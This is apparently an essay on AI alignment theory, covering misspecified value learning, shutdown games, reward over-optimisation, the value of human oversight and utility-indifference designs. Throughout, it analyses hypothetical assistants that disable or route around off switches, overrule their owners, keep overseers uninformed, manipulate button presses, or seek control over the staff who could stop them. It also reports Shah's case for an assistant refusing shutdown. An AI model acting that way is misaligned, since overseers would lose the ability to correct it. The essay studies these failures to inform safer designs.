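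## What happens when the learned model is confidently wrong

Bayes' rule divides 100% of the probability among the hypotheses an assistant already has, even if none of them is true. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the probability usually goes to one hypothesis. An assistant can therefore become certain of something false because of misspecification, an error in the assumptions it learns with. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's belief concentrates on whichever hypotheses come closest to the truth, even if they are still far from it. Closeness here means a low Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another.

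### Certain of a false account

Suppose the teacher takes the train on 60% of her visits to her grandchildren because her sister, who can't stand coaches, comes along. When the teacher travels alone, she prefers the coach. The assistant can't represent whether her sister is with her. As before, it considers only a one-unit preference for the train, which implies she would take the train 73% of the time, and a one-unit preference for the coach, which implies she would take the train 27% of the time.

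Each train journey adds 1 to the log-odds and each coach journey subtracts 1, so the log-odds rise by an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per journey. After 50 journeys, the average log-odds are 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1 and a probability of 99.995% that she simply prefers the train. Because results vary by chance, about 77% of assistants in this position would be more than 99% sure that she prefers the train, and about 2% would be more than 99% sure that she prefers the coach.

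If she then asks for the coach because she is travelling alone, the log-odds fall from 10 to 9. The assistant is still 99.99% sure that she prefers the train, and it treats her request as one of the mistakes it expects her to make 27% of the time. If it acts on its own belief, it books the train for every visit and is wrong on 40% of them.

An assistant can become just as sure when neither hypothesis is better. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes a case in which two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, yet chance leaves the learner strongly convinced of one of them. If the teacher chose by coin toss before each journey, then after 50 journeys the assistant would have a nearly 50% chance of being more than 99% sure of one preference or the other. The paper also cites a result by Grünwald and Langford for problems with infinitely many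 hypotheses, in which the learner may keep moving from one bad hypothesis to another and never settle on the best one. More generally, according to *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020), a misspecified learner's stated confidence can be arbitrarily far from how often it is right.

### Carey's shutdown games

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how such an error affects the argument that an uncertain assistant will accept shutdown. In the first of several small games, an assistant chooses between a safe plan worth 1 to the person and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky plan is worth either 2 or −50. Only the person knows θ, and the assistant learns about it from her orders.

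There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the assistant values the risky plan at 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it chooses the risky plan whatever it learns about θ and whatever the person orders. In 5% of cases the assistant is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. That lowers her average by 2.5, while the most she can gain in any game is 2. Even with the best way of giving orders she loses about 1 on average, so the game is not worth playing.

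Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the assistant decides for itself whether to obey it, because the faulty assistant expects to gain by carrying on. Carey then supposes that the programmers hard-code the assistant to shut down whenever the button is pressed. The person can now order the safe plan, and order a shutdown if the assistant starts on the risky one. She gets 1 from a working assistant and 0 from a faulty one, for an average of 0.9.

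This protection fails if the assistant can reach its goal without passing through a state where the button works. The assistant knows it will have to obey the button and that people occasionally press it by mistake, so it takes the other route, and the loss of 50 comes back. Carey tries two repairs. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes an assistant that works properly shut down too, which leaves the person with nothing. The second is a reward equal to whatever the assistant would have earned by carrying on. This works if taking the other route reduces the assistant's reward. But if that route increases its reward even slightly, perhaps because the assistant can use the button's parts for something else, the assistant still takes it.

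Carey chose these numbers to make the point. With the same payoffs, the first game would be worth playing if the chance of a sign error were below about 6%. But whatever the numbers, a faulty assistant violates the off-switch theorems' assumption that its belief is correct given its evidence. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that people can check, rather than on every part of the system being right.

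### How near is near enough

A sign error is about as bad as an error can be. Russell was discussing a much smaller error when he told Yudkowsky that people would still get 99.9% of the best possible result if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one only 0.1% different. Yudkowsky doubted that any known learning rule would get that close. Alexander points out in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* that even a system whose utility function is 0.1% wrong has the same reason to resist shutdown as one that is badly wrong.

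Russell defines "0.1% different" by the result of maximising the function, so the reply is true by definition. Designers can't measure that result before the system acts. They can measure how often the function predicts people's choices, how many of the things people value it includes, or how closely its scores follow people's ratings. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a function that is nearly right by one of these measures also gives nearly the best result when maximised.

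### Leaving out something a person values

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an assistant whose reward function includes only some of the attributes of the world that a person values. Resources are limited, so having more of one attribute eventually means having less of another.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content to users. Its owners value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of the four, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total of 16, and the function the system maximizes includes only revenue and engagement. As the system increases these two equally, the total rises to 20, where all four are at 5. It then falls to about 14, where revenue and engagement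 are at 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The owners would see a real improvement at first and might take it as evidence that the function was right.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss has no limit if two conditions hold:

- Any large enough change to the world, in any direction, makes it either impossible or bad for the person.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

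Under these conditions, maximising any incomplete function eventually makes the person's utility arbitrarily low. This is true however many attributes the function includes, even if it leaves out only one in a thousand.

For example, suppose the teacher values her spending money, s, and the estate she will leave her grandchildren, h. Together they can total at most 10 units. Her utility is 2 − exp(−s) − exp(−h), so each extra unit of either is worth less to her than the last. The assistant's utility function counts only her spending money, and the assistant can borrow against her estate.

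| Spending money | Estate | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 12 | −2 | −5.4 |
| 15 | −5 | −146 |

The loss is limited if either condition fails. If nobody will lend to her, her estate can't fall below zero and she keeps at least half of the best possible result. If every unit of spending money or estate were worth the same to her, moving units from one to the other wouldn't leave her worse off.

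The example also partly supports Russell, because giving the estate far too little weight does much less harm than leaving it out. If the assistant gave the estate a thousandth of its proper weight, it would choose about 8.5 units of spending money and 1.5 of estate. Her utility would be 1.79, 90% of the best possible. A broad prior that gives every attribute at least a little weight could therefore prevent the worst outcomes.

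But a small weight in the wrong place can also do great harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses reward functions that give slight value to something useful only as a means. Suppose the teacher is saving for a trip worth 100 points to her, and saving for another one would take 40 months. If the assistant's reward function adds 5 points for each month that she has the savings, the assistant will never book the trip, because it gets 5 points a month by leaving the savings alone and only about 2.5 by booking.

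In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove a minimum for how much information designers would have to supply to make a fixed function safe for a very capable agent. The minimum has two factors. The first is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome, and the second is roughly the number of safe outcomes designers would have to list before one turned out to be attainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes for the first and millions or billions for the second.

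These estimates depend heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. In the simplest case that Marklund and colleagues analyse, if 1% of outcomes are safe, one in a million can be attained, and the agent has to reach a safe outcome half the time, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. The agent might need more than this minimum, but the amount is no longer prohibitive. Their main theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Human values are more regular, since a rule such as "don't kill anyone" covers a vast number of outcomes. A second version of the theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still treats the groups as unrelated.

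### Errors in the model of human choice

An assistant that considers every possible utility function may still learn the wrong one if it is wrong about how people choose. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reported both discouraging and encouraging results on how much harm such an error does.

When people choose from a continuous range, such as how hard to press a pedal, an assistant can get their reward function badly wrong even if its model of their behaviour is almost right. Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of observed choices, and any limit on how far the model may be from the person's real behaviour, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the inferred reward function is more than half the largest possible. To prove this, they construct a person whose behaviour differs from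 the model at exactly the choices in the data, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

If we further assume, roughly, that coming to like something more never makes a person less likely to choose it, then the average squared error in the inferred reward function is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour. Hong and colleagues tested this with simulated people who overestimated their control over events or cared too little about the future. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players often crashed because they misjudged gravity. As the model of the players improved, so did the inferred reward function, and small errors in the model never caused large errors in the inferred reward function.

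Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues measure the distance between two reward functions by comparing their numerical values. Two functions with tiny values can be very close by that measure and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders. They instead use a measure that is 0 when two functions rank all courses of action identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. By this measure, no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward function can guarantee a small error in the inferred reward function, however closely the model matches the person's real behaviour.

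They also prove that even the smallest mistake about how much someone discounts the future can leave an error of about 0.5, meaning the inferred and true reward functions are nearly unrelated. In the earlier example, the bonuses at the railway station cancel for someone with a discount factor of 0.9, so an assistant that assumes 0.9 cannot tell whether they are part of the teacher's reward function. If her discount factor is really 0.95, each visit to the station leaves her with 9 − 0.95 × 10 = −0.5. Bonuses a thousand times larger would leave her with −500, and the assistant still couldn't detect them. The same problem arises if the assistant is slightly wrong about what her actions lead to. A mistake about β, her reliability, doesn't cause this problem because it changes only the scale of the inferred function.

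Skalse and Abate show that designers can't get a guarantee without further assumptions, but Hong and colleagues show that typical errors in simple tasks are much milder than the worst case. An assistant that favours small, simple reward functions would not normally add enormous bonuses at a railway station. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the reward functions in this way, but warn that the restriction might exclude the true one.

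The type of error matters too. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared assistants that knew which bias a simulated person had with assistants that assumed the person was noisily rational. The wrong assumption did much more damage than the biases themselves. In one case, a person who looked only four steps ahead walked towards a small reward nearby because they couldn't see a larger one further off. The assistant that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the two rewards were about equally good.

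### Optimising hard against a learned reward

Even a small error in a reward function can matter if the system searches for whatever scores highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the score as the true value plus an error. In their model, how good the best-scoring options are depends on how often very large errors occur. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that selecting for a high score remains useful even when selection is strong. With a correlation of 0.99 between score and true value, the two stay related among the best-scoring options until the system selects about one option in 50 billion.

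If very large errors are more common, the best-scoring options are mostly ones with large errors, and selecting harder can make the true result worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough guide to how far selection is safe in that case:

| Correlation between score and true value | Smallest share of options it is safe to select |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | top 49% |
| 0.99 | top 14% |
| 0.99995 | top 1% |

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds that the link between error and true value matters. The outcome is worst when large errors occur mainly where the true value is low. Investments may be like this, because a fraudulent fund can look better than any honest one.

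Experiments with language models show a similar pattern. Leo Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that as a system optimised harder against a learned reward model, the true reward first rose and then levelled off or fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how over-optimisation depends on the amount of data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each prompt, they then picked the response that a smaller model scored highest, out of up to 8,192, and scored it with the large model.

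They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is how far the system moves from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence. Beyond a K of about log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. The logarithm makes progress very slow. If every comparison is relevant to the question at hand, the theoretical limit rises from 3.8 standard deviations above an average response with 600 comparisons to 5.2 with 300,000. The formula fitted the results well, although for the smallest models a plain log M fitted about equally well. Real people may be harder to learn from than another reward model.

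The proof by Aouad and colleagues also supports Russell on one point. If each option's score is the correct average of what it might be worth, given the data, the best-scoring option is on average worth exactly its score. Over-optimisation arises because real reward models don't calculate this average correctly. An assistant with a correct prior, a correct model of human choice and enough computing power would avoid the problem. A misspecified assistant would still over-optimise, because its averages would be wrong too.

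More powerful evaluators are not a reliable solution. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that a judge model that reasons better is not necessarily more resistant to over-optimisation, and that over-optimisation can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

### Proposed remedies

The most direct remedy is to give the assistant more hypotheses. Researchers have built models of people who dislike risk or who are impatient in the way real people are. Others have tried to learn the model of human choice from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect such models to keep improving but never to be completely free of error. They note that learning the model ran into serious practical difficulties, and that learning it together with the preferences runs into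 the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described. Carey notes that reasoning over every possible world and every possible utility function is intractable, so designers would have to use shortcuts, each of which could contain mistakes.

Another remedy is to check whether even the best hypothesis fits the data. The assistant that is 99.995% sure about the train expects about 37 train journeys in 50 and sees 30. If its hypothesis were true, it would see 30 or fewer about 3% of the time, so this is only a weak warning. At the same rate, it would see 120 in 200. The chance of seeing that few would be less than 1 in 10,000, and the assistant should realise that something is wrong. Bayes' rule alone would never reveal the poor fit, because it only compares the two hypotheses with each other.

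But this check can fail once the assistant considers more hypotheses, such as weaker preferences for the train. A preference of 0.4 units predicts that the teacher takes the train on 60% of journeys, which is exactly what the assistant sees. The assistant then passes the check, although it still knows nothing about the sister and still books the wrong ticket whenever the teacher travels alone. To find the mistake, it would have to notice what the coach journeys have in common.

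In the test by Milli and colleagues, an assistant obeys at first and checks whether its model explains the orders. Carey describes a more serious way this test can fail. Suppose a fault makes the assistant treat two different actions as the same, and it always carries out the worse one. The person keeps choosing the better action, and the assistant records that it predicted her perfectly. It passes the test and then does the wrong thing every time. If the better action is shutting down, it will ignore every order to shut down.

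Designers could also make the assistant learn more slowly by giving each piece of evidence less weight than Bayes' rule does. With half the usual weight, the assistant would be 99.3% sure about the train after 50 journeys instead of 99.995%, and would reach 99.995% after 100. Slower learning gives people more time to notice a mistake, but it doesn't correct the mistake, and it makes a correctly specified assistant less useful in the meantime.

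Developers can limit how hard the system optimises without first finding the error. They already do this by keeping a trained model close to its original behaviour or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some function based on very little information will improve on doing nothing useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. They also point out that the same limits reduce what the system can do for people. An assistant that searches only a few well-known funds is unlikely to find a disastrous one, but also unlikely to find anything the teacher couldn't have found herself.

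The last remedy is to keep correcting the function while the system is in use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can prevent the loss in their model. At regular intervals, the person gives the assistant a new function containing the attributes that matter most to her then. Each step makes her better off if the assistant sacrifices omitted attributes only to improve the included ones and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. If it can also leave omitted attributes as they are, repeated updates lead to the best attainable result. In the teacher's case, she would see her estate shrinking and tell the assistant to protect it before it borrowed anything. Marklund and colleagues likewise suggest continual learning as a way around their theorem, though they leave open when it would work.

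Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this remedy depends on the assistant not hindering the person's ability to give it a new function. An assistant that is certain its teacher cares only about spending money would expect the new function to make her worse off, so it would have a reason to prevent the correction that would save her estate.

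## What human oversight would add if preferences were almost fully known

Suppose the assistant's candidates included the teacher's true utility function, its assumptions about how she makes choices were about right, and twelve years of evidence have left very little doubt about her preferences. Shah thinks such an assistant could refuse an order to shut down without harming her. People who would still want a working switch have several reasons, some of which don't require the assistant to be wrong about her preferences. She may have information about the world that the assistant lacks. She can't check from outside that its model of her is as good as it seems. She may also simply want to make the decision herself.

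### Facts the assistant does not have

As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted, an assistant that knows exactly what someone wants can still lack a fact that she has. In the file-deletion game, an assistant that never asks averages 1/2, one that always asks averages 1, and one that follows the best plan, asking only about new code, averages 7/4. Her ability to refuse is therefore worth 5/4, the difference between the best plan and never asking, even though the assistant already knows how much she values every outcome.

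Garber and colleagues use a variant of the game to show how an assistant can come to ask less often when the person knows more. It has three versions of the operating system and two types of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Suppose first that she can see only whether she has a version 1 or a version 2. The assistant then does best to ask every time, and she does best to agree only when she has a version 2, which gives an average payoff of 1.

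Now suppose she can see the full version number. She could then block code B on 1.0, which is the worst result, and still allow it on 1.1, but only if she knows that the assistant is asking about code B. If the assistant has no other way to tell her, it can ask about B and run A without permission, so that she can infer from being asked that it has B. The average rises to 4/3, although she is asked half as often as when she knew less about her own computer. If the assistant went on asking about both types, she would refuse on 1.0 and agree otherwise, for an average of 7/6.

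The same thing happens in this example when the person judges each request without considering why the assistant made it. Garber and colleagues prove that giving such a person more information can make the average result worse, because she may start to block actions she should allow, or allow ones she should block. An assistant that wanted the best result for her might then prefer to keep her uninformed.

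Oversight can also fail when the assistant knows a crucial fact that the person able to stop it doesn't. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot that is about to take an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors have detected a failing bracket that the floor operator can't see. The retrieval is worth 430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault, so she values the retrieval at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would let it go ahead if the robot asked. Asking would lose them 100 without changing her decision, so the robot doesn't ask, and will probably bring the stack down. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it when it asked, and they would lose 100 instead of 840.

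The robot in Tong's model can only ask or carry on. If it could also cancel its own plan, a robot that knew the operator's preferences would do so without consulting her. The example is so a stronger argument for teaching overseers what the robot's questions mean than for keeping an off switch. Tong shows that the operator can learn this over repeated rounds, partly from the results she sees and partly from the robot's willingness to ask despite the penalty for doing so.

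That cost limits how much oversight anyone would want. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether it should shut down before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything its owner objected to, but it would be practically useless. In the original file-deletion game, asking about new code is worthwhile only if a question costs less than 5/2. Above that, the assistant does better to decide for itself. But a robot that clears the table without asking can still stop when its owner tells it to, and an owner might give up most of the questions but still insist on being able to stop the robot.

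The possibility that the assistant lacks facts its owner has becomes a weaker reason to keep the switch as the assistant sees more of what its owner sees. An assistant that reads the teacher's post and listens to her phone calls will rarely miss news that she has heard. It may still lack things she has noticed but never put into words, such as a financial adviser's evasive manner over lunch.

### Oversight as insurance

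In an introduction to *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave describes an assistant that is convinced its owner loves vanilla ice cream. She says she wants chocolate, but the assistant isn't persuaded, perhaps because it thinks she is biased against admitting to such a plain taste. An assistant that was right about her would behave the same way and be just as confident, so she can't tell from its behaviour or confidence whether hers is right.

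Shah defends the confident assistant with an analogy. A toddler in a fit of anger may wish its parents were dead. Parents who cared only about the toddler's interests would not kill themselves in response, because that would be terrible for the toddler. Similarly, an assistant that really knows what people want serves them better by staying on when they are wrong to switch it off.

This is hard to fault as a claim about correct assistants. But the analogy is persuasive partly because any adult can see that the toddler is mistaken. Doctors, teachers and courts can also step in when parents are wrong, a safeguard that exists because some bad parents are as sure of themselves as good ones. When an assistant overrules the teacher about a fund that only it has analysed, there may be nobody who can tell which of them is mistaken and step in.

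Shah concedes that assistance games may have very narrow safety margins. A slightly wrong model of how people choose could produce a slightly wrong reward function, and that might be enough for a catastrophe. He also agrees that the margins are even narrower for an assistant nobody can switch off. But he doubts that designers could easily make a mistake large enough for an assistant to approve of murder, because there is so much evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

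One reply to Shah was that this depends on where the evidence comes from. Everyday actions reveal little about how people would rank radically different futures, because almost nothing anyone does today affects which of those futures comes about. Shah answered that people can simply tell the assistant that some of those futures would be terrible. He added that designers should ideally use an AI system to work out a good model of human choice while they can still turn the system off. Even on Shah's view, oversight is useful until the model is good enough, and somebody other than the assistant has to judge when that is.

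Whether to keep the switch after that depends on what it costs and what it might save. Suppose 1,000 retired people have assistants like the teacher's. All the assistants have passed every available test, but ten have a fault that the tests did not reveal. Owners of sound assistants sometimes stop them by mistake, and the blocked actions cost each owner £200 a year. A faulty assistant would lose its owner £100,000, but with a working switch, half of these owners would notice in time to stop it.

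In the first year, the switches save 10 × 0.5 × £100,000 = £500,000 and cost 990 × £200 = £198,000, so they are worth having. More generally, if f is the share of assistants that are faulty, d the chance that an owner stops a faulty one in time, L the loss this prevents and B the cost of blocked actions, the switch is worth keeping when

f × d × L > (1 − f) × B

| Change to the example | Share of faulty assistants above which the switch is worth keeping |
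|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Owners notice only one fault in ten in time | 2% |
| Blocked actions cost £2,000 instead of £200 | 3.8% |
| A faulty assistant would lose £1 million | 0.04% |
| A faulty assistant disables its switch first | No share is high enough |

The switch is not always worth keeping. Over ten years, blocked actions would cost each owner £2,000. If a fault causes its loss only once, more than 3.8% of the assistants would have to be faulty for the switches to be worth keeping, but in this example only 1% are. The argument for keeping a switch as insurance is therefore much stronger for systems that could do enormous or irreversible harm than for one that manages a modest savings account.

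An assistant that does the same calculation for itself can reach a different answer. Suppose all 1,000 assistants have models that fit the evidence, and each puts its own chance of being faulty at 1 in 10,000. By that estimate, a switch saves £5 and costs £200, so every assistant would disable its switch. This would be the right decision for 990 of them, and their owners would gain a total of £198,000 in the first year. The other ten owners would lose an extra £500,000 between them. Better reasoning by the assistants wouldn't solve this, because the faulty ones may be reasoning correctly from a false model. The owners can do better by using the 1% figure, which they get from comparing many assistants.

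The last row of the table shows that the off switch protects people only if faulty assistants leave it alone too. Carey proposed a small, checkable shutdown module for this purpose.

The wrong people can also gain the power to correct an assistant. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* answers a critic who complained that safety researchers object whatever an AI does, calling it dangerous if it resists attempts to change its values and easily turned evil if it doesn't. The post replies that researchers had been arguing for almost a decade that AIs should not fight such changes. The critic is right that there is a trade-off, but it is less severe for shutdown than for retraining. A thief who retrains the teacher's assistant could have it empty her accounts, while switching it off would only deprive her of its help. Designers could reduce the danger by letting more people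 stop a system than change it.

Giving people better ways to object would also reduce the value lost by keeping human oversight. Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds in which the assistant proposes a plan and the person tells it to shut down. The assistant correctly concludes that the plan was bad, but it has another that might be good and can propose it only if it stays on. It therefore stays on despite the order, does nothing for the rest of the round, and tries again in the next. If the person can also say "wait", she can reject one plan without giving up the rest. An order to shut down then means that she expects nothing good from any of them, and an assistant that trusts her judgement has no reason to stay on.

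The assistants that disobeyed in these games mostly paused or became more cautious, and were unlikely to carry out the plan the person had rejected. Freedman and Gleave suggest that such "near-corrigible" behaviour might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, although they have shown this behaviour only in very simple games. Gleave would prefer an assistant that asks when it is really uncertain to one that asks about everything, as long as its uncertainty is calibrated, meaning it is right as often as it expects to be. The owners of the 1,000 assistants have no way to check whether their own assistants are calibrated.

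### Wanting to decide for oneself

The original off-switch game and Garber and colleagues' version leave out one possible benefit of oversight, which is that the person gains something from making the decision herself. In both, an action is worth the same whether the assistant simply takes it or first gets permission, so the games also leave out any burden of asking.

Suppose that in the original file-deletion game each question is worth v to her, because she likes to have the final say. Always asking is then worth 1 + v, and asking only about new code is worth 7/4 + v/2. If v is more than 3/2, the assistant should always ask, even though this leads to worse decisions about the code. Garber and colleagues caution that a payoff function may not capture everything a person prefers, so the plan that maximises it may not be the one she wants.

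Russell includes autonomy among the preferences that a machine should satisfy. In the long run, people don't want to depend on machines so heavily that they lose their own abilities, and Russell thinks it would be a disaster if most people lost their skills and sense of purpose. A well-designed machine would therefore sometimes refuse to help, much as parents eventually stop tying a child's shoelaces.

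This might well keep people capable, but it doesn't give them the final say. When someone asked for help with their shoelaces, the machine refused because it had its own view of what would be good for them. If the teacher's assistant decided that the teacher should do her own accounts to keep her mind active, it would likewise be overruling her to protect her abilities.

The philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom explains what is missing. On this theory, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. Pettit compares a dominated person to a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes, because the horse gets its way only for as long as the rider allows. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies the theory to AI, quotes Pettit's requirement that there be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more or less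 without penalty. An assistant that knew the teacher's preferences perfectly might never close a door she wanted open, but it would still have the power to do so.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, concludes that even a benevolent superintelligence would make people unfree. Sparrow argues that they would still be unfree if the AI asked them what they want, listened to their deliberations and then carried out their wishes, because power must be "hostage to reason". Those who hold power must justify its use in terms that other people accept, and those people must be able to stop them if the justification fails. The ultimate check on governments is that citizens can overthrow them. An off switch that the AI can't disable would give people a similar check.

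A guarantee that the AI will never want to harm anyone doesn't satisfy Sparrow either, since the AI could still harm people if it wanted to. Designers might try to make it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that they could do this to a superintelligence, and points out that fixing its motives in place would increase the risk that its idea of people's interests differs from their own.

Many people hold a less demanding view of freedom, known as negative liberty. On this view, the teacher is free as long as nobody actually prevents her from doing what she wants, so an assistant that never interferes doesn't reduce her freedom. Sparrow thinks this view ignores the effects of unequal power. Whichever view is right, if the teacher minds living at the assistant's discretion, that is one of her preferences, and an assistant that leaves it out has an incomplete model of her.

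Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that Sparrow's argument proves too much. A perfectly good God could also interfere in people's choices without their control, so anyone who accepts the argument should hope that God doesn't exist. Luck also imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to attack alien civilisations to protect its life of luxury. An AI that could never act against people's interests would let this happen, while an AI able to do so might prevent it, which seems better. Luck therefore thinks people should not want complete freedom, but as much as they can have while something could still stop them for the right reasons. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have this kind of power over their children because removing it would harm the children more.

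This is a good argument against treating freedom as the only thing that matters, but it applies to atrocities, and the teacher is only refusing to change funds. Luck accepts that children are vulnerable in ways adults are not, so a parent's authority doesn't automatically extend to running an adult's finances. The argument also requires the AI to be the right kind of agent, and Luck isn't especially confident that a friendly superintelligence would be. People would need some way to find out whether it was, which is the same problem the 1,000 owners had.

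### Whether an assistant would protect this preference

An obvious reply is that a good enough assistant would already take all this into account. If the teacher wants the final say, an assistant that knows her preferences will know that and let her have it.

The reply works best for an assistant with one user. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) points out that an AI can care about people's welfare without protecting their power to overrule it, since it can, without hurting anyone, make them less likely to use that power. The incentive to do so is stronger when a system serves many people and only a few can stop it. Suppose it serves a million people and 100 staff can switch it off. If the system adds up everyone's welfare, even ruining the lives of all 100 would reduce the total by only about 0.01%. Under Clark's assumptions, gaining control over them would be worthwhile if it improved the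 overall result by more than that. Clark assumes, among other things, that the system places no value on being corrected. A system that expected the staff's corrections to be useful would have a further reason to leave them alone, and that reason would not shrink as the number of users grew.

The teacher is her assistant's only user and overseer, so harming her would defeat its purpose. The assistant would still weigh her wish to decide against everything else she wants. In the earlier savings example, the assistant is 99% sure that she would be better off in the new fund, and she refuses one in five funds that would be right for her. Letting her decide has an expected loss of about 2.3. If the assistant thinks that having the final say is worth 3 to her, it will leave the decision to her. If ten times as much is at stake, the expected loss rises to about 23, and the assistant will overrule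 her. She would therefore keep control only over minor matters, unless the assistant has also learned that she cares more about deciding when more is at stake.

It could easily learn the opposite. For twelve years she has let the assistant pay her bills and answer her routine letters without checking. That may mean she doesn't much care who decides, or that she is happy to delegate because she can take any decision back. Both explanations predict the same behaviour while the switch works, so the assistant couldn't tell which is true by watching her delegate. If it settled on the first, it might remove the switch that had made her willing to delegate.

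She could tell the assistant outright that she always wants the final say. If it modeled her well, it would give that statement a lot of weight, and it might conclude that no financial gain could outweigh her wish. But it would obey her only while its estimate of her preferences stayed the same. If it later decided that she had said this out of habit, or that she would change her mind on reflection, it would have a reason to stop obeying, and it would treat her objections as more evidence to interpret.

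An assistant that understood this worry, and believed it mattered enough to her, would have a reason to give up some of its power by helping her install a switch it could not disable. Her control would then no longer depend on what the assistant believed about her. But an assistant that underestimated how much she cared would see no reason to help install the switch, and if it already had the power to refuse her, she could not force it to.

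## Designs that accept correction without relying on uncertainty

Designers can build in a reason for an assistant to stop, rather than relying on it to work out that the teacher should have an off switch. That reason stays the same however much the assistant learns about her. Researchers have proposed several such designs, and AI companies now ask for something similar in the documents they use to guide their models.

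### Obeying a person and benefiting them

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* separates two things people want from an off switch, which are that it works and that having it leaves them no worse off. Their main definition, shutdown instructability, combines three conditions. In a version of the off-switch game they are:

- **Obedience:** if the person says "off", the assistant shuts down.
- **Vigilance:** she says "off" whenever, given what she has seen and heard, she expects stopping to be better than carrying on.
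- **Caution:** shutting the assistant down at the start would do no harm on average.

Carey and Everitt proved that an assistant and person who meet all three conditions do no harm on average, but doing no harm on average doesn't mean they meet the conditions. Nayebi (2025) proves in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent. An assistant might obey every order and still lose the teacher's savings because she never opens her statements, or it might make her richer while ignoring her orders.

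Only obedience depends entirely on how the assistant behaves. The designs below try to make the assistant obedient, and most leave vigilance to the teacher.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong's indifferent agent, described earlier, receives compensation for any change to its utility function. Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent has one utility function for its normal task, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. If nobody presses the button, its utility is U_N. If somebody does, its utility is U_S + θ, where

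θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

With p as the probability of a press, the agent's expected utility is

(1 − p)·E[U_N | not pressed] + p·(E[U_S | pressed] + θ) = E[U_N | not pressed]

The probability p has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely for its own sake. This holds even if the agent fully knows the teacher's preferences. If it knows that she is wrong to stop it, the compensation equals exactly what it expects to lose.

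But the formula rewards the agent for good results given that nobody presses the button, and the agent can improve those results without improving anything else. In the savings example, the new fund is worth 80 if it does well and 0 if it fails. If the teacher's decision to press has nothing to do with the fund, the assistant values the fund at 72, as before. If the assistant arranges for her to press the button whenever the fund fails, the fund succeeds in every case without a press, and its value to the assistant rises to 80. The assistant would give up anything worth less than 8 to arrange this, although the teacher's money does no better.

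Soares and colleagues recognised this problem, which they call "managing the news". One fix is to base the compensation on what would have happened if something had stopped the press from registering. The fund is then worth 72 again, whenever she presses.

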